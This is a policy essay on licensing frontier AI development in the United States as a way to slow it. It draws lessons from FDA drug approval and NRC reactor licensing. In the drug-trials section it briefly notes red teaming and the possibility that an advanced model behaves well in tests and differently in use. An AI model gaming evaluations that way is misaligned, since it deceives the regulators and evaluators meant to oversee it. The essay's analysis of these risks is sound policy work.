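# Licensing frontier AI development in the United States as a way of slowing it

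## What a license to develop frontier AI is and how it slows development

A license is a regulator's permission to do something that is otherwise illegal. Governments license banks, airlines and power stations. Since 2023, some researchers, senators and company heads have proposed that the United States also license frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Under such a rule, a company could not train such a model, or could not offer it to customers, until a public body had examined the evidence and given its approval.

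No federal statute requires such a license today. A June 2026 presidential order set up a voluntary arrangement for AI companies to share models with federal evaluators. As a 2026 Hoover Institution paper notes, the order's text says it may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

Licensing slows AI development because approval takes time, whatever its purpose. A developer has to assemble proof, wait for review, answer questions and perhaps change the model and apply again. How much licensing slows development depends on procedural details, such as which step needs approval and what happens when the regulator misses a deadline.

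### Licensing and its weaker relatives

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by a mostly Stanford team of lawyers and computer scientists, defines licensing as authorization to do something the law otherwise prohibits. Registration can look similar, since a company that has to register usually may not start until it has filed. But the agency only receives and keeps a registration, which the article compares to checking a box, whereas it reviews a license application, deliberates and may refuse it. A developer that applies for a license, unlike one that registers, therefore doesn't know on the day it files whether it can go ahead.

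A notice requirement demands even less: the company only has to tell the government about a large training run before starting it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats notice as the first of several stages. Companies would first announce their largest runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and eventually need a regulator's approval for particular runs. He describes a similar progression for testing. Companies would at first only share the results of their own safety tests, then outside bodies would do the testing, and eventually a regulator would use the results to decide whether the model can be released. Until that last stage, testing takes up the developer's time, and a bad result may embarrass the company or attract a prosecutor's attention, but it does not block the model's release.

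A developer must get a license before it acts, whereas a fine comes afterward and slows only a company that fears it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contrasts licensing with enforcement after the fact, in which a supervisory authority publishes the names of companies that break safety standards, fines them and, in bad cases, shuts them out of the market. The white paper's contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich market economies, draws the same distinction for regulation in general, with licensing before an activity begins and inspection and enforcement typically later.

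The labels are unreliable, though. A rule's effect on the pace of development depends more on whether developers must wait for a decision. American pesticide "registration" is in effect a license, because it requires a full weighing of costs and benefits before approval. Guha and colleagues add that a disclosure duty can work as a license, or even a ban, if complying costs enough. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl 2016) distinguishes specific permits, where an agency gathers facts and deliberates about one applicant, from general permits, where it describes a category of activity in advance and lets anyone who fits proceed. A general permit for every training run that meets a published security standard would legally be a license, but it would hardly delay anyone because the agency would not decide on each run.

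### Company, training run, release

A license can cover a company, a training run or a model's release. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish development from deployment and say in a footnote that regulators could license either the activity or the organization doing it at each stage.

A company license works roughly like a bank license. The developer shows once that it is fit to develop frontier AI, for example that it can protect its models from theft and keeps a register of incidents. It can then build any model the license conditions allow. The developer has to wait when it first applies and when it renews the license, but a new model adds no further wait unless the conditions require one.

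A training gate requires a developer to get approval before training a model. The hardware itself could enforce the license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would not carry out a very large training run without a cryptographic key from an authority, which the developer would get after passing an audit. The key could expire after a set time, so that the authority could revoke it by not renewing it, or it could cover only one particular run.

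Anderljung and colleagues argue for intervening before there is a model to examine because a finished model can do harm before anyone releases it. Thieves may steal it or staff may leak it. Companies use models internally and try them out on small groups of paid testers well before launch. Some models may never be meant for launch, only for producing things the developer then sells. A release gate, which requires approval before a model goes to anyone outside the developer, covers none of these cases.

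Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how such rules would fare in American courts, distinguish two kinds of release. A developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which lets anyone who has them run it. Or it can keep the weights and answer customers' requests over a network, through an API. A regulator can later order an API switched off but can't recall published weights, so there is a case for stricter requirements on publishing weights. Developers also update their models constantly after release, and Guha and colleagues ask when an update is so substantial that the developer should have to reapply. Requiring a new application for minor updates would mean many more reviews, but a looser rule would let the model on sale gradually become different from the one the regulator approved.

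Most of these proposals add a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under the rules. The usual figure is 10^26 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. That is about five times the total Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Regulators would rather sort models by what they can do, but that is often unknown until after training, so the proposals use the size of the planned training run, which is known beforehand. The threshold also keeps the number of applications down. Belfield expects only a few companies to cross it, once or twice a year each, and wants it to rise over time.

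A fixed threshold may not keep the number of firms needing a license low for long. In *Certified Safe*, a detailed proposal for an AI regulator based on aviation practice, Salvador (2024) worries that progress will bring many more firms over the threshold and create a backlog of applications. A fixed threshold can also miss capable models trained cheaply. Salvador notes that the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (roughly, adjustable numbers), and that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it.

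### Who must prove what, and what silence means

Salvador uses the term "approval regulation" for the general scheme, in which a firm may not sell a product, and in some industries may not develop it, until a regulator accepts experimental evidence that it is safe. The burden of proof lies with the developer, whereas the government has to prove a violation before it can impose a fine. For frontier AI, the developer would probably submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mark and Scher would require developers to make that case before development starts.

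Who bears the burden of proof affects the speed of development because there is a lot of doubt about whether models are safe. Crash tests imitate common crashes, but as Guha and colleagues point out, a general-purpose model has no particular task, and the full range of its uses may be unknown when the developer finishes it. Belfield argues that a training run should not happen if regulators cannot satisfy themselves that the risk is low enough. When the developer has to prove safety, unresolved doubts hold the model back, whereas it could go ahead despite them if the government had to prove danger.

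Anderljung and colleagues sketch an intermediate category for models in which assessors have found no severe risk but remain notably uncertain. The developer could release such a model under extra restrictions and close monitoring, and the regulator could clear it after a period (they suggest 12 months as an example). The developer would face more conditions but lose less time. Deciding what evidence should satisfy a regulator is a separate design problem.

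Another part of a license's design is the default on silence, which determines whether a model may proceed or must wait if the regulator has not decided by its deadline. European law on service businesses generally treats silence as approval, with exceptions on public-interest grounds, and starts the clock only when the application is complete. American administrative law is vaguer. Agencies must act within a reasonable time, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay*, courts have no strict rule on how long is too long. They weigh factors including danger to human health, the agency's competing priorities and the harm to whoever is waiting, and the result is hard to predict. A company that releases a model every few months would gain little from suing over a delay, even if it won.

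If an application is approved automatically when the regulator misses its deadline, the deadline limits the delay, but an overworked regulator lets models through unexamined. If the developer must keep waiting for a decision, the delay has no limit, and a cut in the regulator's budget can slow AI development as effectively as a new law. A licensing statute that did not address missed deadlines would presumably leave developers waiting, since development stays illegal until the license is granted.

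### Where the time goes

Licensing could delay development even before the first application. It requires an agency, rules on who must apply and standards for judging the evidence, and Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the law review article, predicts that these will take "months, if not years" to establish. Whether developers have to stop in the meantime depends on whether the legislature makes the prohibition take effect when the regulator starts work or later.

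After that, each application takes time to prepare, to wait in the queue, to be reviewed and, if it fails, to be reworked. The preparation time is easy to overcount, because developers already test their models and assess risks before expensive runs. Belfield thinks that sharing this work with a government would add no significant burden. He may be right about the paperwork, but a test that satisfies a company's own managers may not satisfy an outsider with the power to refuse, and the delay from preparation is the time needed to produce the extra evidence. In Salvador's scheme, the regulator and the developer agree on the list of requirements and the plan of experiments while the model is training, so this part of the work overlaps with training that would happen anyway. The experiments come after training and do add delay.

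The queue is the wait before review begins, and its length depends as much on other companies' applications as on the developer's own. Review is the time the regulator's staff need to check the evidence and ask for more. Rework begins if the regulator rejects the application or withholds approval for now. Belfield lists what a regulator might then demand: more tests, more safeguards around the released model, or further training on different data. Some of these take days. Further training can change the model's behavior, which may call earlier test results into question and require the developer to repeat part of the process.

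### An illustrative example

In this hypothetical example, a developer finishes a new model every 6 months, and a review takes 3 months from application to approval, with no queue and no refusals.

Suppose a developer takes 6 months to build each model and the regulator takes 3 months to review it. If only release needs approval, the developer can start on the next model while the regulator reviews the last one. The public gets every model 3 months late, but a new one still arrives every 6 months. If the developer must instead wait for approval before starting the next training run, and can do nothing useful in the meantime, a new model arrives every 9 months. The pace falls by a third, from six models every three years to four.

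| Model | No license | Only release needs approval | Next run waits for last approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | month 6 | month 9 | month 9 |
| 2nd | month 12 | month 15 | month 18 |
| 4th | month 24 | month 27 | month 36 |
| 8th | month 48 | month 51 | month 72 |

A release gate and a chained training gate both delay the first model by 3 months. By the eighth model, the delay is still 3 months under the release gate but has grown to two years under the chained training gate.

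If a developer must wait for the review of one model to end before it starts building the next, and building takes T months and review takes R, its pace falls to T/(T + R) of what it was. A review of the same length therefore reduces the pace by a larger fraction as building gets faster. If the developer learned to build a model in 3 months, a 3-month review would halve its pace.

The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is that the developer does no useful work during the review. If it can get 2 months' worth of preparation done in that time (collecting data, trying out methods on small models below the threshold), the cycle is 7 months and the loss is a seventh. The second is that the regulator will not consider the next training run until it has finished reviewing the last model. A training gate does not strictly require this. A developer could apply for its next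 run while the current model is still training, and might have permission by the time it needs it. But regulators may well want to see the previous model first. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using test results from existing models to predict the dangerous capabilities of planned ones, and a regulator who relies on such predictions has a reason to wait for the last model's results before considering the next run.

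If the regulator can finish only a limited number of reviews a year, that limit caps approvals for the whole industry, however short each review is and however fast any one company works. As long as yearly applications exceed the limit, the wait grows from year to year.

### Delay as a cost and delay as the aim

The people who have made the most detailed proposals for licensing AI want it to make AI safer, and they see the delay it causes as a drawback. Anderljung and colleagues would require licenses only for the highest-risk activities and keep the regulatory burden as small as possible, partly because a heavy burden could also delay safety research. Belfield wants a threshold so that low-risk training runs are not "unnecessarily caught and slowed". Salvador lists minimizing overhead among the main challenges and hopes for innovation that is both fast and safe.

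Mark and Scher come closer to wanting restraint for its own sake. Their subtitle refers to constraining dangerous AI, and they discuss gating development before superintelligent systems exist. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has also co-written a paper on the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI activities. But they do not specifically endorse putting licensing first, and they treat slow administrative procedure as an obstacle, stating in one section heading that a flexible agency must be fast.

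A licensing system meant to slow AI development would have legal precedents. Guha and colleagues observe that governments use licenses both to maintain minimum standards and to limit the amount of an activity, such as pollution. The argument for doing the same with AI would be that capabilities are advancing faster than the means of checking them, and that delay would allow time for better tests, safer designs and new law. That argument depends on the time being used for the work that matters. Guha and colleagues warn that onerous licensing could amount to a partial ban at home while other countries continue development, and that slower updates leave known faults in place for longer.

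A regulator that could do a thorough review in a day would satisfy supporters of licensing who want safety, but not those who want delay. The second group would need the law to set a waiting period or cap the number of licenses. They would also need it to require a license before training. On the figures above, requiring one only before release would not change the pace of development, and the companies would have the newest models internally a few months before the public did. Supporters of delay would also need Congress to authorize it openly. An agency that deliberately delayed reviews under a statute directing it only to judge safety would invite lawsuits over unreasonable delay, which American courts already hear.

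## Drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites several proposals to regulate AI in the same way, and the White House made the comparison again in 2026. Drug approval is a useful case for studying how much licensing might slow AI development, because economists have argued for fifty years over how much approval slows the drug industry, and they have counts of new drugs from before and after the main change in the law.

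### How the burden of proof moved to the drug makers

Until 1938 an American company could sell a medicine without testing its safety. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had safely used as tablets and powder to treat streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company had checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died after taking it, many of them children with sore throats.

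Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, describes how the FDA put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to work recovering the bottles. Selling a deadly drug was legal at the time, and the agency could seize this one only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none.

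Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Before selling a new drug, a company had to file an application with reports of its safety tests. The government could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or if it had too little information to judge. But the application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the agency intervened, and the agency could postpone that date to the 180th day at most. If reviewers missed the deadline, the drug could go on sale unexamined. In 1960, the FDA had seven full-time and four part-time staff to review all the country's applications, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), a history by a Washington public broadcaster.

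That September one of the reviewers, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. She found the evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical research. She thought that Merrell, the company applying to sell the drug, had not shown it was safe, though she did not necessarily think it was unsafe. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. Merrell complained to her superior, but Kelsey kept asking for better evidence. After a report in a British journal linked the drug to nerve damage, she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia connected thalidomide with severe birth defects. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of these defects worldwide.

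Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market, but it still reached American patients through testing. The 1938 Act exempted drugs that companies sent to experts for investigation, and FDA officials assumed this meant a few dozen clinicians. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian, John Swann, says that over 1,000 doctors gave thalidomide to some 15,000 to 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women. About 10 of the 17 American cases of thalidomide birth defects came from this so-called investigation. Requiring approval before AI models are released would leave a similar loophole if developers could give unapproved models to large numbers of "testers".

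The *Drug Amendments of 1962* tightened the rules on investigation and required companies to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Under the old law, a company could sell a drug if the FDA missed its deadline for refusing it. The FDA now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but the company could not sell the drug without an approval, even if the deadline had passed. *Certified Safe* presents the change as an extension of the time for refusing a drug from 60 days to 180, which understates it, since the agency could already take 180 days under the old law.

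### Permission to test and permission to sell

A drug company today has to go through FDA review twice. It first tests a new molecule on animals. Before giving the molecule to people, it has to send the agency the results and a plan for the human trials, a requirement that the 1962 law authorized. At this stage the company still doesn't need the agency's explicit approval, and it can start the trials 30 days after filing unless the agency orders it to wait.

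Trials then run in phases. Phase 1 tests for basic toxicity, typically in healthy people, and phases 2 and 3 test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company submits all the results in an application to sell the drug, and it cannot sell the drug unless the FDA explicitly approves the application. After approval, the FDA can still require more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

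Requiring the FDA's permission to test a drug on people restricts development, because a company can't produce the evidence it needs for approval without those tests. But this requirement applies later in development than a license to train an AI model would. A company needs the FDA's permission to test a new molecule on people, but generally not to make it. Requiring permission before a training run would be more like requiring a license to synthesize the molecule.

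One reason to require approval that early is that a finished model could be stolen. This risk hardly arises with drugs, and drug law offers no precedent for dealing with it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it and use it for something else.

### The fall in new drugs after 1962

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the classic attempt to measure what the amendments cost. He counted new chemical entities (previously unmarketed drugs with a single chemical formula) separately from other new products, which were mostly combinations of existing drugs.

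| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the amendments, so Peltzman forecast what it would have been. Using data for 1948 to 1962, he estimated how the number of new chemical entities introduced each year depended on the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. From this he projected about 41 a year after 1962. Companies introduced about 16, and he attributed the entire gap to the amendments. He then compared the value of the effective drugs that patients had lost with the money they had saved on ineffective ones, and found a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases.

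There is some reason to doubt the forecast. It rests on 15 yearly observations, and the averages in the table obscure a steep fall that began before the law. Companies introduced 63 new chemical entities in 1959 and only 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery that was never observed. He also left safety to a longer study, so the article's overall assessment of the amendments doesn't count any disaster they prevented.

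Peltzman's claim that the amendments did not improve the quality of new drugs is even weaker. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations, he found reason to question 16 of 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62 (20%) and 9 of 94 introduced in 1964–70 (about 10%). He thought the difference was statistically uncertain. He also calculated that people spent so little on ineffective drugs before 1962 that eliminating this waste entirely would not have justified the law.

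Critics of the FDA used comparisons with Europe, which don't depend on a forecast, to show an American "drug lag". Peltzman cites counts by Wardell in which the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a fall of 54% relative to Britain. Peltzman's model attributes a larger drop to the law, and the two sets of figures together imply that British introductions also fell, by roughly a quarter. Perhaps discoveries were becoming harder everywhere, or companies had become more careful after thalidomide. Peltzman argues instead that the American law deterred development for both markets, because most new British drugs came from firms with large American sales. The counts don't show which explanation is right, or how many of the missing drugs would have been any good.

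*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) goes further than Peltzman and concludes that the agency "kills and harms, on net". It also draws a comparison with off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed. Because those drugs have already passed safety tests for some other use, good results from off-label prescribing would be evidence against requiring proof of effectiveness for every use, but much weaker evidence against requiring proof of safety.

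Even with these doubts, a fall of around half would be a very large slowdown, and much of it probably came from the tests rather than waiting for the agency. Carpenter and Ezell hold that the main cost of approval regulation is the experiments a company must run before the regulator decides. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and development time had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. If AI followed the same pattern, the standard of evidence regulators set would affect the pace of development more than the time they took to review applications.

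Other countries did not exploit the American slowdown by keeping their own standards low. European regulators had long accepted cheaper experiments and less documentation, but according to Carpenter and Ezell they moved toward the American approach, and many observers now consider them stricter than the FDA.

### Why a regulator may wait too long

When an approved drug injures people, journalists find the victims and Congress asks who signed the approval. If a good drug is approved two years late, some patients die who would have lived, but hardly any of their families will know that the delay was the reason. An official who expects blame only for approving a harmful drug has a reason to ask for one more study, even when approving the drug now would prevent more deaths than it would cause.

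Everyone at the agency learned this lesson from thalidomide. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts that President Kennedy gave Kelsey the highest honor open to a civil servant for refusing to approve the drug. She deserved it, but a reviewer who approved a useful sedative six months early would be unlikely to receive a similar honor. Swann says that the press paid much closer attention to the agency after 1962 and that the public expected more of it.

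Peltzman found that hospitals adopted new drugs later than doctors elsewhere, perhaps for a similar reason. After one year, new drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 14% of sales in their categories outside hospitals, but under 6% in hospitals. Three years later the hospital share had doubled to about 12%, close to the share elsewhere. He suggested that large institutions fear mistakes that would affect many patients and attract publicity, though he allowed that committees might simply be slow.

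The FDA also faces some pressure to approve drugs faster. The applicant notices every month of delay, as Merrell did, and sometimes the public does too, as it did during the pandemic, when people could see the harm caused by waiting. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent economics paper, credits the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits.

An AI regulator would probably lean toward delay for the same reasons. An attack carried out with a model it had approved would be front-page news, but nobody could identify the discoveries lost by delaying a model. Whether this leaning is a fault depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. Extra caution that leads to deaths when applied to a heart drug may be sensible for a technology that could do irreversible damage.

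### Company fees and review deadlines

The FDA's average review time for a new drug rose from about seven months in the late 1950s to 33 months by 1991. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers and the agency commits to deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that a 1997 revision shortened the deadline for standard reviews to 10 months and kept it at 6 months for priority drugs. Critics warned of a conflict of interest, a version of the capture problem, because the FDA would depend on money from the companies it regulated.

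The average review time fell from 33 months to 19 in the ten years to 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. It was still well above 10 months, presumably because the FDA can meet a deadline by asking for more evidence, which the company then has to come back with. The FDA had promised to decide on 90% of applications in time, but no law required it to, and a drug was not automatically approved if the decision was late.

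Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, studied how the deadlines affected safety with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared approval times before and after the deadlines were introduced, using all the new molecular entities that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. According to the Harvard News Office (2008), companies were later more likely to withdraw these drugs for safety reasons, revise their manufacture or change their labels.

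Rushed reviews are a plausible cause of the problems with drugs approved just before a deadline, though reviewers did not choose at random which drugs to rush. Another possible explanation is that difficult cases take longest, so the drugs still under review near a deadline are riskier to begin with. But in that case, drugs that ran past the deadline should have had the most problems, and the study found fewer problems among drugs that got additional time. The FDA disputed the findings and, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, prepared a rebuttal.

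Psychiatric Times quotes Carpenter and his co-authors as recommending "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines," which they said would keep the efficiency of short reviews without the added risk. An AI regulator could follow that advice more easily than most regulators, since a handful of wealthy developers could pay for a large staff. Supporters of licensing who are counting on a shortage of reviewers to slow AI down should expect those developers to offer to pay for more reviewers.

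### What drug trials have that AI tests lack

Drug reviewers know roughly what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades learning how to measure the damage and estimate its likelihood. A trial gives the same molecule to many patients, so common side effects show up often enough to count. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of similar knowledge about AI perhaps the most important obstacle to copying the FDA. Some of the harms people fear from frontier models have never happened, and nobody has a complete list of them, let alone their probabilities.

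The usual substitute is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behavior. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators run on banks, and note that the tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to look for what they have already imagined. Training might also encourage an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use, whereas a drug has the same composition in a trial as in a pharmacy.

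The FDA also judges a drug for particular uses. The law requires the drug to be safe and effective under the conditions of use on its label, and reviewers can weigh a serious side effect against the disease the drug treats. A general-purpose model has no such label. A regulator could still judge whether the model gives dangerous help with weapons, for example, but would have no single benefit to weigh against that risk.

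An AI model is also harder to define for review than a drug. A drug's molecule is the same for every patient, so researchers can combine the experience of thousands of people. Developers keep updating their models, and customers alter them too, so reports from different users may in effect concern different products.

Drug regulators also have a lot of help. Doctors control prescriptions, insurers decide which products to pay for, and hospitals and professional bodies oversee trials. AI has few such institutions, although very large training runs need so much computing power that data center operators could detect them. Even with this help, enforcement of drug rules is imperfect. One study that Carpenter and Ezell cite found that, five years after drugs were approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

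People who have examined the analogy disagree about whether a regulator should approve AI applications or the models underlying them. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the AI industry, thinks that FDA methods transfer best to particular applications, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and does its job, and that the challenges of applying them to the underlying model may be intractable. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws lessons from the FDA for overseeing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. AI Now's approach is easier to carry out, but it would do little to slow frontier development, because a developer could keep training new models while a hospital, for example, waited for approval of a diagnostic tool built on an earlier one.

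Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they suggest that governments could start with lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, and learn from them. They also acknowledge that Congress strengthened drug law after disasters that were terrible but limited, and that a gradual approach offers little protection if the first severe AI disaster is hard to recover from.

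## Nuclear reactor licensing in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a company may build and run a civilian power reactor. It intervenes earlier than the FDA. A power company needs permission before it pours the concrete for a reactor, much as an AI developer would need permission under a training gate. Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that regulators supposedly stopped. No American company began building a reactor between 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and 2009. Researchers disagree about how much licensing contributed to that gap.

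### From two licenses to one

Every American power reactor that started up before 2023 went through two rounds of licensing. The company first applied for a construction permit, submitting details of the site and a preliminary design, which it could finish during construction. When the plant was nearly complete, the company submitted the final design and applied for an operating license. NRC staff and an independent advisory committee reviewed both applications, and opponents could contest either one at a hearing.

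Because a nuclear plant needed one license to be built and another to operate, a company could spend billions on it before knowing what the second license would require. The Long Island Lighting Company had nearly finished its Shoreham plant when the NRC, in response to the Three Mile Island accident, began requiring detailed evacuation plans. The county refused to take part in the planning. The plant cost over $5 billion and never sold power commercially. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it needed separate approvals to train and release a model, and the regulator set the standard for release only after training.

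In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined license, which covers construction and operation, and Congress confirmed it in 1992. A reactor vendor can also have a design certified once, for use at any suitable site. The combined license lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant has to pass before the operator loads fuel, so the company knows before it starts building what the NRC will check at the end.

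Under either route, the legal standard is "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The Atomic Energy Act does not define the phrase. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC can't consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, though it may do so when deciding whether to require more. The applicant bears the burden of proof and can't build if the NRC fails to decide.

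The applicant also pays for the review. The NRC bills for staff time, at roughly $300 an hour in recent years, so every additional question adds expense as well as delay. Applicants spend far more on preparing the evidence than on these fees, which are small compared with the cost of a reactor. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) treats the fees as negligible.

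### How long reviews take

| Review | Submitted | Approved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse AP1000 design | March 2002 | January 2006 | about 4 years |
| AP1000 design, amended | May 2007 | December 2011 | about 4½ years |
| Combined license for two AP1000s at Vogtle, Georgia | March 2008 | February 2012 | about 4 years |
| NuScale small reactor design | December 2016 | January 2023 | about 6 years |
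| NuScale design, larger version | December 2022 | May 2025 | about 2½ years |

The Vogtle review overlapped with the second AP1000 review because Westinghouse was still changing the design that the plant's owners wanted to build. In 2009 the NRC adopted a rule on aircraft impacts for new reactors, and later that year it rejected Westinghouse's revised shield building, the outer structure around the reactor. By 2012 the owners and their contractors were in an $800 million dispute over late regulatory approvals, according to Forsyth and colleagues. They also disputed excavation costs and design changes.

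Most of Vogtle's delay came after it had its license. The owners had planned to open the reactors in 2016 and 2017 but opened them in 2023 and 2024. The expected cost had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020, and the final cost was over $30 billion. A sister project in South Carolina, VC Summer, received its license a few weeks after Vogtle. Its owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

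NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took six years to certify the design. Its staff finished the technical review in August 2020, and turning their approval into a formal regulation took more than two more years. NuScale's first customer, a group of Utah utilities, canceled its project in November 2023. By then the NRC had certified the design, but the projected price of the electricity had risen by about half.

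### Did licensing stop construction?

Some companies obtained licenses and didn't use them, which is some evidence against the claim. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licenses for 14 large reactors, but companies have completed only the two at Vogtle. The other licensees had permission to build, but natural gas was cheap and demand for electricity was flat. Licensing may still have discouraged construction by making the approved designs expensive, so the argument is largely about costs.

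The fullest account of how costs rose is the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1986 study of plants begun between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars, plants begun in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun in 1974–75 cost about $3,100. Roughly three quarters of the increase came from using more labor, materials and equipment in each plant. The rest came from interest and other costs that accumulate with time. If licensing had only delayed the plants without changing them, it would mostly have increased these time-related costs.

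The reason plants needed so much more labor and material is harder to establish. The Energy Information Administration found that a 1% increase in construction time was associated with 1.2% higher costs, even excluding interest, but it did not conclude that time itself was the cause. New safety rules could force a company to redo finished work, which lengthened the project and exposed it to more new rules. Bad management could also lengthen a project and waste labor. The agency could not separate the effects of the two, and called for detailed histories of individual plants to do so.

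Builders did not see any of this coming. Utilities that started plants in 1974–75 expected to take 68 months on average, and took 132.

#### The evidence against regulators

American reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build, according to a 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. Nordhaus cites these figures again in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. The "overnight" costs they compare exclude interest, so high interest rates can't directly explain the difference. After the accident, the NRC paused licensing and imposed hundreds of new requirements, including on plants already under construction.

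Nordhaus also identifies an earlier jump. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that nuclear regulators had to consider environmental effects much more thoroughly. By his account, licensing stopped for two years while regulators rewrote their rules, and reactors completed afterward cost about 25% more and took more than two years longer to finish. He argues that regulation raises costs mainly by making reactors more complex in order to avoid tiny risks, rather than through paperwork.

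The comparison around Three Mile Island probably exaggerates the accident's effect. By 1979, companies had already finished many of the quicker reactors begun in the early 1970s, so a disproportionate number of those still under construction were slow for other reasons. At least one reactor subject to the new rules was built quickly anyway. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the 2016 paper.

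#### Other explanations

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accept that the Three Mile Island accident raised costs through new requirements and longer construction. But they object that the original paper leaves out interest, a large expense for a plant that takes a decade to build, and note that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) had argued that the industry already faced serious economic obstacles. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities had ordered reactors expecting this to continue. When growth fell by more than half, they no longer needed many of them.

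Weak demand can explain cancellations, but it can't explain why the plants that companies finished used so much more labor. The early cancellations also don't rule out regulation as a cause, since the Calvert Cliffs ruling and other new requirements came before them. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) complained in *Apples and oranges* that their critics confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimated and final costs.

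There is good evidence that management affected costs. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities which managed construction themselves paid about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager under the same federal rules, although the more capable utilities may have been the ones that chose to manage it themselves. According to interviews cited in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other crews.

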